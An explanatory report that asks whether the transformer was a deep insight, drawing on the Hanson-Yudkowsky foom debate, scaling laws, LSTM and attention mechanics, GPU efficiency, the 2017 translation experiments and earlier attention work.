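# Whether the Transformer Was a Deep Architectural Insight

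## The dispute and four tests of a deep insight

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern artificial intelligence. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a system for machine translation. Developers have since built nearly all leading language models on it, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People still disagree about whether it was a deep insight, meaning a compact idea about AI design that accounts by itself for a large advance. Skeptics see it as a well-timed recombination of existing parts that succeeded mainly because it let developers use more computing power.

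The disagreement matters for forecasts about AI. If a few compact ideas drive progress, a small group that finds the next one could get far ahead of others, perhaps before any outsider noticed. If progress comes from computing power (“compute”), data and thousands of small improvements, it should be more gradual and more widely shared, since no single group produces all of those.

The question has become more pressing now that AI systems do part of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They ask whether such automation could compress years of progress into months through better software alone, and they find mixed evidence on whether compute would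 prevent this. If the experiments that test new ideas must grow in step with the largest training runs, a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how many clever researchers, human or artificial, are working. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains in economists' terms that this objection assumes compute and cognitive labour are complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Someone who expects deep insights expects thinking to substitute for compute at least some of the time.

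A sudden lead does not require a deep insight, though. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI systems improving their successors would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A long run of small improvements could do this, provided each one arrived faster than the last.

### Ten insights or thousands

The best-known statement of both positions is a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their 2008 blog posts, the transcript of a 2011 live debate and several later essays. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly to far beyond human ability. In Kaj Sotala's summary on page 507, Hanson gives less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless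 to overwhelmingly powerful.

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that “decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems” (page 142), and gave Newton's calculus as one example. He held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, the basic structure of a thinking system, and that architecture is “mostly about deep insights” (page 406). His model case was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things influence which others, together with rules for updating probabilities across it. In the 2011 debate he estimated that completing an understanding of intelligence would take about ten more insights the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, “definitely not one” and not a thousand (page 445). He offered this as an impression from reading the field, and it is hard to see how he could have based the estimate on anything firmer.

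Yudkowsky thought a decisive lead might take even fewer insights. Hanson objected that an AI in a basement would need a great many powerful architectural ideas to outcompete the world, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough (page 450). He pictured a small team combining its own new insights with published ones to build an AI that could reprogram itself (page 436).

His strongest evidence was that chimpanzee brains have nearly the same areas as human brains, and evolution had only about five million years to separate the two, yet chimpanzees play no part in science or the economy. A modest change in design seems to have had enormous consequences. Hanson agreed that the consequences were enormous, but on page 495 he attributed the human advantage to the accumulation of culture through language, which gives little benefit below a threshold and a great deal above it. He also asked,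 even if one architectural change did matter that much, how many more like it remain to be found.

Hanson gave most of the credit to what he called content, the many small modular features of a system, rather than to its architecture, the few features that everything else depends on. He compared a mind to a city (page 446). Few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because a city's worth lies in the many people doing many specific things in it. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had key ideas decades early but still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users (page 10). Yudkowsky answered, in Sotala's summary, that Engelbart's tools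 affected too little of his team's work. If a tool makes a 50% improvement to something that accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team gains only 2.5%, which may be too little to help it find the next improvement.

Some of Hanson's claims bear directly on the transformer. He thought powerful architectural insights were “quite rare” (page 496). On page 497 he reported the usual lore among older AI researchers that proposed new architectures almost always rearrange older ones, and added that most AI successes come when falling hardware costs let people apply old methods more vigorously. He offered no count of cases to back the lore, which is testimony. On page 355 he calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million, and he considered even that nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world.

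Hanson also guessed, on page 144, that insights follow something like a power law in scope, with many narrow ones and a few that help with a wide range of problems. This is more compatible with Yudkowsky's view than it may seem, because the share of progress that comes from broad insights depends on the exponent, which Hanson did not give. If insights of ten times the scope are ten times rarer, each tenfold band of scope contributes the same total. Narrow insights account for most of the progress if broad ones are rarer than that, but a handful of broad ones do if they are somewhat more common.

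Readers have since disagreed about which man won the debate, and the few-insights view still has defenders. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects someone to discover a “simple(ish) core of intelligence”, and he takes the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. He guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. But he does not think that today's language models contain this core, so evidence that the transformer was not a deep insight would not refute him.

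In 2008, Yudkowsky might not have listed it either. On page 346 he described a plan to run the best available neural network on a supercomputer that matched the brain's processing speed, as an example of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence. He seems to have thought that an insight included knowing why a method works.

### Networks, loss and compute

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between rounds. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

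The parameters start out random, and training sets their values. The training program runs the network on real text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

The error, called the loss, is −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which is also better when lower. In this example it is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

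Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a transformer, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Loss falls fairly regularly as compute increases, and a formula fitted to this pattern is called a scaling law. Its simplest form is *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. (Many versions add a constant for the part of text that no model could predict.) The exponent *b* is usually small. With *b* = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%.

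When the exponent is small, even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. Suppose an old and a new design both have an exponent of 0.05, but the new one's loss is 5% lower at every level of compute. To match that loss, the old design needs (1/0.95)^(1/0.05), or about 2.8, times as much compute. Researchers call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. It stays the same at every scale as long as the two exponents are equal. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so an idea that looks minor in a small experiment can matter a great deal in a large one.

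### Four tests

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave criteria for deciding whether a particular invention was a deep insight. The four questions below are this report's own, written for the case of the transformer.

*Was the idea new?* Hanson's remark about rearrangement suggests this test. Nearly every invention has older parts, so almost none would pass a strict version. A fairer test is whether anyone had put the parts together in that way before, or had believed it would work. Leaving out a component that everyone else thought necessary can be a new idea even when all the remaining parts are old.

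*Was its effect large?* The compute-equivalent gain measures this, and its value depends on the scale and on the design used for comparison. The natural comparison is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the design that led language modelling before 2017. Hanson's imagined insights, each worth a factor of two, provide a rough yardstick. Yudkowsky's definition also requires breadth: the insight must reduce the computation needed across a whole range of problems, so a large reduction on one task would not be enough.

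*Could another design have worked about as well?* If other designs reach nearly the same loss when researchers train them with equal care, then the transformer was one of several ways to achieve similar results, and its absence might have delayed progress without preventing it. This is perhaps the most important test for the forecasts, because a group cannot count on keeping its lead if its secret has good substitutes. It is also hard to apply, because the rival designs that researchers test today benefit from years of experience with transformers, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed after 2017 without them.

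*Did it make a difference in kind, or only in efficiency?* The difference is only in efficiency if the older design could have got the same result with more compute, and in kind if there is something the older design could not do however long its developers trained it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a result that needs a million times the available compute is out of reach for everyone. Still, a mathematical limit on what a design can compute is a different sort of evidence from a measured saving in compute.

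An insight can pass some of these tests and fail others, as in an episode that Yudkowsky recounts for another purpose on pages 138 to 140. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one new fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this threshold between its fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, and it did.

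The reactor embodied a new idea, but its last layer was only more of the same material. Something else could have replaced it, since Yudkowsky notes that near the threshold, pulling a control rod out another twelve inches could have a similar effect. Yet the layer made a difference in kind, between a reaction that fades and one that keeps itself going. Whether its effect was large depends on the measure. Yudkowsky compares a multiplication factor of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006, a change of about a tenth of a percent. Over ten thousand rounds of fission, the lower factor shrinks a neutron population to about a four-hundredth of its size, and the higher one multiplies it by about four hundred.

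## How an LSTM and a transformer process text

An LSTM and a transformer begin and end in the same way. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers set by training. At the end, a matrix turns a vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In between, a part of the network called the sequence mixer carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model makes its prediction. The two designs differ most in this part.

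### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries two vectors along as it goes. The cell state *c* is its memory. The hidden state *h* is its output at each step, and it also serves as an input to the next step. At step *t* the network joins the previous hidden state and the new token's vector *x*ₜ into one longer vector, [*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ], and makes six calculations. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) sets them out in the standard form:

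- forget gate: *f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₁)
- input gate: *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₂)
- candidate content: *g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₃)
- output gate: *o*ₜ = σ(*W*₄[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₄)
- new cell state: *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ
- new hidden state: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Training sets the matrices *W* and the vectors *b*. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate is a list of fractions. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.8, and at this step its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate 0.2 and its candidate −0.5. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62. If the output gate is 0.5, the matching entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28.

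When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged for any number of steps (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). This lets an LSTM remember, for example, that the subject of a long sentence was plural. The original design of the 1990s had no forget gate. In *LSTM* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared the later standard version with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants was significantly better, and removing the forget gate or the final tanh hurt performance most. The tasks were small by today's standards and did not include language modelling, but the result suggests that further changes to the gates would have brought little improvement.

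The equations also force a computer to process tokens in order. Every gate at step *t* takes *h*ₜ₋₁ as an input, so the computer cannot finish step 1,000 until it has finished step 999. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the same restriction applies in reverse during training, when the program works back through the sequence to find how each parameter affected the error. To do some of the work in parallel, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, split each matrix product into a part that uses *x*ₜ and a part that uses *h*ₜ₋₁. A program can compute the first part for many tokens together, since the whole training text is available from the start, but it has to compute the second part one step at a time.

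The LSTM's memory is also restricted, because whatever it will need later about the text so far has to fit into *c* and *h*, which stay the same size however long the text is. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a translator in which one LSTM read an English sentence and a second wrote the French from the first one's final state. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and each layer kept two vectors, so 8,000 numbers had to hold the English sentence regardless of its length.

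A finding from that project shows how much the distance between related words hurt the LSTM's translations. Sutskever and his coauthors reversed the order of the English words and left the French as it was. The BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6, and perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Reversal does not change the average distance between a word and its translation, but it puts the first few English words close to the first few French ones. The researchers thought this made the early stage of training easier, but said they had no complete explanation.

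### One block of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for every token, rather than a running memory of this kind, and updates all the vectors together in a series of blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used six blocks to read the source sentence (the encoder) and six to write the translation (the decoder). The vectors in its base model had 512 entries. Most of today's language models keep only the decoder, without its connection to an encoder, so the description here covers only the decoder.

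The first part of a block is self-attention. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with every key (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results), which gives a score for how well the two match. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* puts the whole operation on one line:

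Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ)*V*

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. The example below uses invented numbers, with three tokens and two entries per key, so that it can be worked out by hand.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| said | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 10) |
| she | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |

The query of "she" has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0 and 1.41. Raising *e* to these powers gives 16.92, 1 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03, so the weights are 0.768, 0.045 and 0.187. The output for "she" is 0.768 × (10, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (5, 5), or about (8.61, 1.39). Most of the output comes from "Mary", and a later block can use this link between the two words.

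A language model must predict tokens without using them as input, so the decoder applies a mask, which replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity before the softmax. Since *e* to that power is zero, later tokens get no weight. For "said", the remaining scores are 2 and 4, the weights are 0.196 and 0.804, and the output is about (1.96, 8.04). "Mary" is the first token, so all the weight goes to "Mary" itself and the output is (10, 0). With the mask, the program can process a passage of 1,000 tokens in one pass and train on 1,000 predictions at once, each made without using the token being predicted.

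Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ, so with 64 entries a typical score has a magnitude of about 8. At that size, a modest difference between scores gives nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes in the parameters then have almost no effect, which makes it hard for training to improve them. Even in the example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "Mary" from 0.768 to 0.867.

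A single averaging operation blends everything it retrieves, so the base model runs eight of them, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 entries. The network joins the eight outputs into a vector of 512 entries and multiplies it by one more matrix. Because the heads are small, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-size head.

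Apart from the mask, nothing so far depends on word order, so exchanging "Mary" and "said" in the example would leave the output for "she" unchanged. Vaswani and his coauthors therefore added a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Its entries come in pairs, sin(*pos*/10000^(2*i*/*d*)) and cos(*pos*/10000^(2*i*/*d*)), where *pos* is the token's position, *i* numbers the pairs and *d* is the length of the vector. The fastest waves repeat about every six positions, and the slowest have a period approaching 63,000 positions.

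The second part of the block is a feed-forward network, max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂. It expands each vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets negative entries to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. It applies the same matrices to each position separately, so information moves between tokens only in attention. The feed-forward matrices hold about 2.1 million parameters per block, compared with about 1.05 million in the attention matrices.

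Two more components make a deep stack of blocks trainable. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, so the part only has to compute a change to the vector. Layer normalization then rescales the vector's entries to a standard mean and spread. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) reports that removing layer normalization made training unstable in both a transformer and a strong LSTM translator.

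### Operations, steps and distance

Vaswani and his coauthors argued for self-attention by comparing layer types on three measures. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the length of each vector and *k* the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must follow one another | Longest path between two positions |
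|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² × *d* | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | *n* × *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *k* × *n* × *d*² | constant | logₖ(*n*) |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, the first column gives 1.28 million operations for self-attention and 13.1 million for a recurrent layer. The counts are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,120 tokens self-attention needs ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer.

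The entry leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, so it understates how much arithmetic self-attention does on short texts. If we count every multiplication in the equations above, an LSTM layer with 512 cells needs 8*nd*², or about 105 million for the 50-token sentence. The attention part of a transformer block needs 4*nd*² + 2*n*²*d*, about 55 million, and the feed-forward part adds another 105 million. A complete block therefore does about one and a half times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer of the same width, so if transformers train faster, it is not because they do less arithmetic per layer.

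The second column shows a much larger difference. The LSTM has to take 50 steps in sequence for this sentence and 5,000 for a text of 5,000 tokens. A transformer block takes the same few steps in both cases.

The third column concerns how hard it is to learn a connection between distant words. In self-attention, any two positions are one step apart. For the first token to affect the fiftieth in an LSTM, its information must survive 49 updates, and the training signal must travel back through the same 49. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 0.6% of the original value after 49 steps. At 0.99 it leaves 61%, so an LSTM can carry information that far, but only if training finds the right gate settings.

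### Why the hardware favors large matrix products

Developers train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) reports that an NVIDIA H100 has 132 processing units and main memory that delivers up to 3 terabytes a second. Memory speed often limits how fast a GPU works. NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance* gives the older V100 a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and a memory speed of 900 gigabytes a second. The V100 must therefore do about 139 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

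How close the V100 gets to its peak speed depends on how many operations a task performs per byte of data moved. Multiplying one vector by a matrix takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number in the matrix. If each number takes up two bytes, that is one operation per byte, and the V100 runs at less than 1% of its peak. If a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix is instead multiplied by 1,000 vectors at once, the chip fetches the matrix once and uses it a thousand times. It then does about 340 operations per byte, including the bytes moved for the vectors. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the general rule that, for square matrices of side *N*, arithmetic grows as *N*³ and data movement only as *N*². It credits this property for much of the popularity of designs that consist mainly of matrix products.

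LSTMs also consist mainly of matrix products, but at each step an LSTM has only one new vector per text to multiply. The usual remedy is to train on a batch of many texts at once. Appleyard et al. used batches of 64 with a hidden state of 512 entries, and found that a simple implementation still reached less than 10% of the chip's peak speed. One step's work divided into 16 tiles, too few to fill the chip's 24 processing units. They then made the program 11 times faster by rearranging the work, for instance by starting on the next layer before the first had finished the sequence. Much of the LSTM's slowness thus came from the software. Larger batches also help, but Vaswani et al. observed that long texts use up the memory they need.

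In 2018, Chen and colleagues measured the remaining gap between LSTMs and transformers. Their improved LSTM translator needed slightly less arithmetic per sentence pair than the large transformer, 28.1 billion operations against 31.2 billion, but each GPU processed 30 pairs a second with the LSTM and 50 with the transformer. Multiplying operations per pair by pairs per second suggests that the same kind of GPU did nearly twice as much useful arithmetic per second on the transformer.

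On newer hardware, Pöppel and colleagues trained models of roughly 165 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using eight H100s. The transformer took 2.9 hours. Replacing its attention with NVIDIA's LSTM code raised this to 4.5 hours, and the group's own LSTM versions took 5.9 to 10.8 hours. NVIDIA's version was only about 1.5 times slower, even though an LSTM needs thousands of sequential steps where a transformer needs one, presumably because large batches kept the chips busy. The transformer also reached a lower perplexity, 17.9 compared with 21.9 to 25.8 for the LSTM versions. Training speed cannot explain that difference, since every model saw the same amount of text.

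### What attention costs

Self-attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the work. This growth matters only for long texts, because in shorter ones the other matrix products in a block take most of the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the ratio of pairwise attention work to everything else in training is about *T*/(8*D*), for a text of *T* tokens and vectors of *D* entries. With 8,192 entries, the two are equal at about 65,000 tokens. At a million tokens, pairwise attention takes about 15 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. Programs can at least avoid storing the full table of scores by working through the keys and values in pieces and keeping running totals.

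The parallelism is also limited to text that already exists. *KV Admission* (2025) describes two phases of using a language model. The model first reads the prompt in parallel, as in training, and then writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. A transformer is as sequential as an LSTM while it writes the answer.

The program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of this store per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per number. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 gigabytes, and a million tokens need 328 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. The 8,000 numbers in Sutskever's translator would occupy 16,000 bytes at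 the same precision, however long the text. Llama is a far larger model, but even a small transformer's store would grow with the text, unlike an LSTM's.

That store takes up space, and reading it back takes time. For a smaller Llama model serving several requests, *MosaicKV* (2026) attributes 84.7% of the time between output tokens to attention at 128,000 tokens of context, and 97.9% at a million. Leading models now accept a million tokens, so developers have evidently decided that long context is worth the extra time and space.

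### The 2017 experiments

Vaswani and his coauthors first tested the transformer on translation, using standard datasets of 4.5 million English-German and 36 million English-French sentence pairs. They trained each model on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days.

The big transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-German, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, which combined several convolutional networks. On English-French it scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best earlier combination. Google's LSTM translator had scored 24.6 and 39.9 as a single model. The base transformer beat every earlier system on English-German with 27.3 but scored only 38.1 on English-French, below several of them. The researchers estimated that training the big transformer took 2.3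 × 10¹⁹ operations. For English-French, that was less than a quarter of what any earlier system in their comparison had used. For English-German, the single-model version of Google's LSTM translator had used the same amount, and two other single models had used less.

The exact scores deserve some caution. *Attention Is All You Need* gives the English-French result as 41.0 instead of 41.8 in one passage, and the abstract of a conference version gives 27.5 for English-German and 41.1 for English-French. How researchers split words and clean up the output can also change BLEU by half a point or more.

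The team then varied the base model one feature at a time and scored each version on a separate set of English-German sentences.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| 1 attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 blocks in each half instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward width of 4,096 instead of 2,048 | 26.2 |
| No dropout (random zeroing of entries in training) | 24.6 |
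| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |

Cutting the depth lowered the score most, though it also removed almost half of the parameters. The choice of position vectors hardly mattered. The team listed one score per variant, with no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little. More importantly, none of the variants removed attention or the feed-forward layers, and none put recurrence back. The experiments show that the model tolerated many changes of detail, but they don't show how much of its success came from dropping recurrence.

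Chen and colleagues, also at Google, rebuilt the LSTM translator with techniques that had accompanied the transformer. These included layer normalization, several attention heads between encoder and decoder, and label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct word. They also changed the arrangement of its LSTM layers. The new model scored 41.00 on English-French and 28.49 on English-German, while the big transformer scored 40.73 and 27.94 under the same conditions. A recurrent model could therefore still match the transformer's translation quality, but it needed 32 GPUs to train on English-French in 120 hours, while the transformer needed 16.

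They also swapped the encoders and decoders of the two models. A transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12 on English-French, slightly above either original model, and the opposite pairing scored 39.92. In this test, self-attention worked better in the encoder and recurrence worked better in the decoder. This counts somewhat against the view that the transformer is simply the superior way to model language, since today's language models descend from its decoder. But the sentences were short, and all of the models could use attention to look back at the source.

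The 2017 paper included one test outside translation, in which a four-block transformer produced the grammatical structure of English sentences. Trained on about 40,000 examples with little tuning, it scored 91.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure. The best earlier system under the same conditions scored 91.7, and its design was specific to grammar. The result was an early sign that the transformer could transfer to other tasks, but one extra task is weak evidence that it would work widely.

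Translation researchers moved to the transformer within about a year. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), almost every system in the main 2018 news translation competition used it, even though Chen and colleagues had by then shown that an LSTM could match its scores. Facebook's entry, which ranked first on English-German, was a transformer. Its developers had made training nearly five times as fast on a single eight-GPU machine by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

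## Earlier attention mechanisms and what was new in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in June 2017, when most of its parts were less than four years old. Researchers had already used attention to translate text, compare sentences and imitate handwriting. Several other teams were trying to build sequence models that a GPU could train in parallel. How new the transformer was depends on how much of its design these earlier systems already had.

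### From handwriting to self-attention

An early version of attention let a recurrent network keep its place in a text while writing it out by hand. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM to turn a line of text into pen movements. The record of the pen is about 25 times as long as the text, and nothing in it marks which movements belong to which letter. Graves therefore fed the network a "soft window", a weighted sum of the vectors for the characters. At each step, the character at position *u* gets the weight

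φ(*u*) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ(κₖ − *u*)²)

The attention window is a sum of ten bell curves, and the network sets their heights α, sharpness β and centres κ. Each centre moves by the exponential of a network output, which is always positive, so the window can only slide forward. That suits handwriting but not translation, where word order often changes between languages. The weights also depend only on a character's position in the text, not on which character it is.

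Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed both restrictions. They suspected that translators did badly on long sentences because the encoder had to fit the whole sentence into one vector of fixed length. Their encoder ran two recurrent networks over the sentence, one in each direction, and kept the states of both at every word. A 50-word sentence then had 50 vectors of 2,000 numbers, where the ordinary model had a single vector of 1,000. Before writing word *i*, the decoder scored every source position *j* with a small neural network:

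*e*ᵢⱼ = *v*ᵀ tanh(*W s*ᵢ₋₁ + *U h*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's previous state and *h*ⱼ is the stored vector. The softmax and the weighted average work as in the transformer, with the decoder's state as the query and each stored vector as both key and value.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" (2014) compared a model with attention to an ordinary encoder-decoder, training each on the same English-French data for about 110 hours. Attention slowed training, so the model that used it completed fewer than half as many updates, but it scored 26.8 BLEU against the ordinary model's 17.8. The ordinary model also got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the model with attention did not, even at 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, the ordinary model translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into the French for "state of health", while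 the model with attention translated it correctly.

The nine-point gain is larger than the transformer's later gain over its predecessors, but the baseline was weak, which makes the gain weaker evidence that attention itself was the real insight. The larger LSTM translator that Sutskever and his coauthors built in the same year scored 30.6 on English-French without attention, while the attention model reached only 28.5 after longer training. Part of this shortfall came from the attention model's 30,000-word vocabulary. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model scored 36.2, slightly above the 35.6 of a conventional translation system.

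Other researchers used attention to read from a separate memory. In 2014, Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine, a neural network that used attention to read and write a table of vectors. Memory networks, from about the same time, stored one set of vectors as keys and another as values. Vaswani and colleagues list a later version, the end-to-end memory network, among their predecessors. It had a kind of recurrence, but it repeated rounds of attention instead of stepping through the text token by token. Its developers tested it on simple question answering and on language modelling.

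In early 2016, Cheng, Dong and Lapata's *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* applied attention within a single sequence. The model was an LSTM that kept its states for all earlier tokens. At each step it scored these states against the new token, averaged them with softmax weights, and used the averages where a standard LSTM would use the previous state. On a dataset of about a million words, this reduced perplexity from 115 to 108 with one layer, and from 115 to 102 with three. The scores at each step depended on the average from the step before, so the model had to process tokens in order, like any LSTM. Cheng and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since people also read from left to right.

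Five months later, a Google team dropped recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). The task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their model used attention to match each word in one sentence with the words in the other, compared each word with its match in a feed-forward network, and added up the results. It was 86.3% accurate with 382,000 parameters. The model of Cheng and colleagues was equally accurate but had 3.4 million parameters.

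The basic version ignored word order. An optional extra layer applied attention within each sentence, with the score

*f*ᵢⱼ = *F*(*a*ᵢ)ᵀ*F*(*a*ⱼ) + *d*ᵢ₋ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are word vectors, *F* is a feed-forward network and *d* is a learned number that depends on the distance between the two words. This raised accuracy to 86.8%. It is recognizably self-attention, with dot products, softmax and some information about position, and it ran in parallel over the whole sentence. Parikh and colleagues even argued, as Vaswani and his coauthors did a year later, that comparing all pairs of words is affordable as long as sentences have fewer words than the vectors have entries.

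Their model was much simpler than a transformer. It applied self-attention once, to fixed word vectors, and produced one of three labels. It still handled word order poorly. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, both versions wrongly inferred that a dog was pulling the carriage.

### Fast weights and the claim of 1991

In *Munich 1991*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, dates "the first kind of Transformer" to 26 March 1991. He now calls that network an unnormalized linear transformer.

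In an ordinary network, the weights (the parameters in its matrices) stay fixed once training ends. In Schmidhuber's design, one network learns to change the weights of another while both process a sequence. Researchers call the changing ones fast weights. At each step, the first network produces two vectors, and the program adds their outer product to the fast weights. (The outer product is a matrix that contains every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other.) With today's names for the vectors, the update and the output are

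*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

*y*ₜ = *W*ₜ*q*ₜ

If the fast weights start at zero, then after *t* steps *W*ₜ is the sum of all the products *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ up to that point. Substituting this into the second line gives

*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢᵀ*q*ₜ)

The bracketed term is the dot product of a key with the query, so the output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is masked self-attention without the softmax and scaling.

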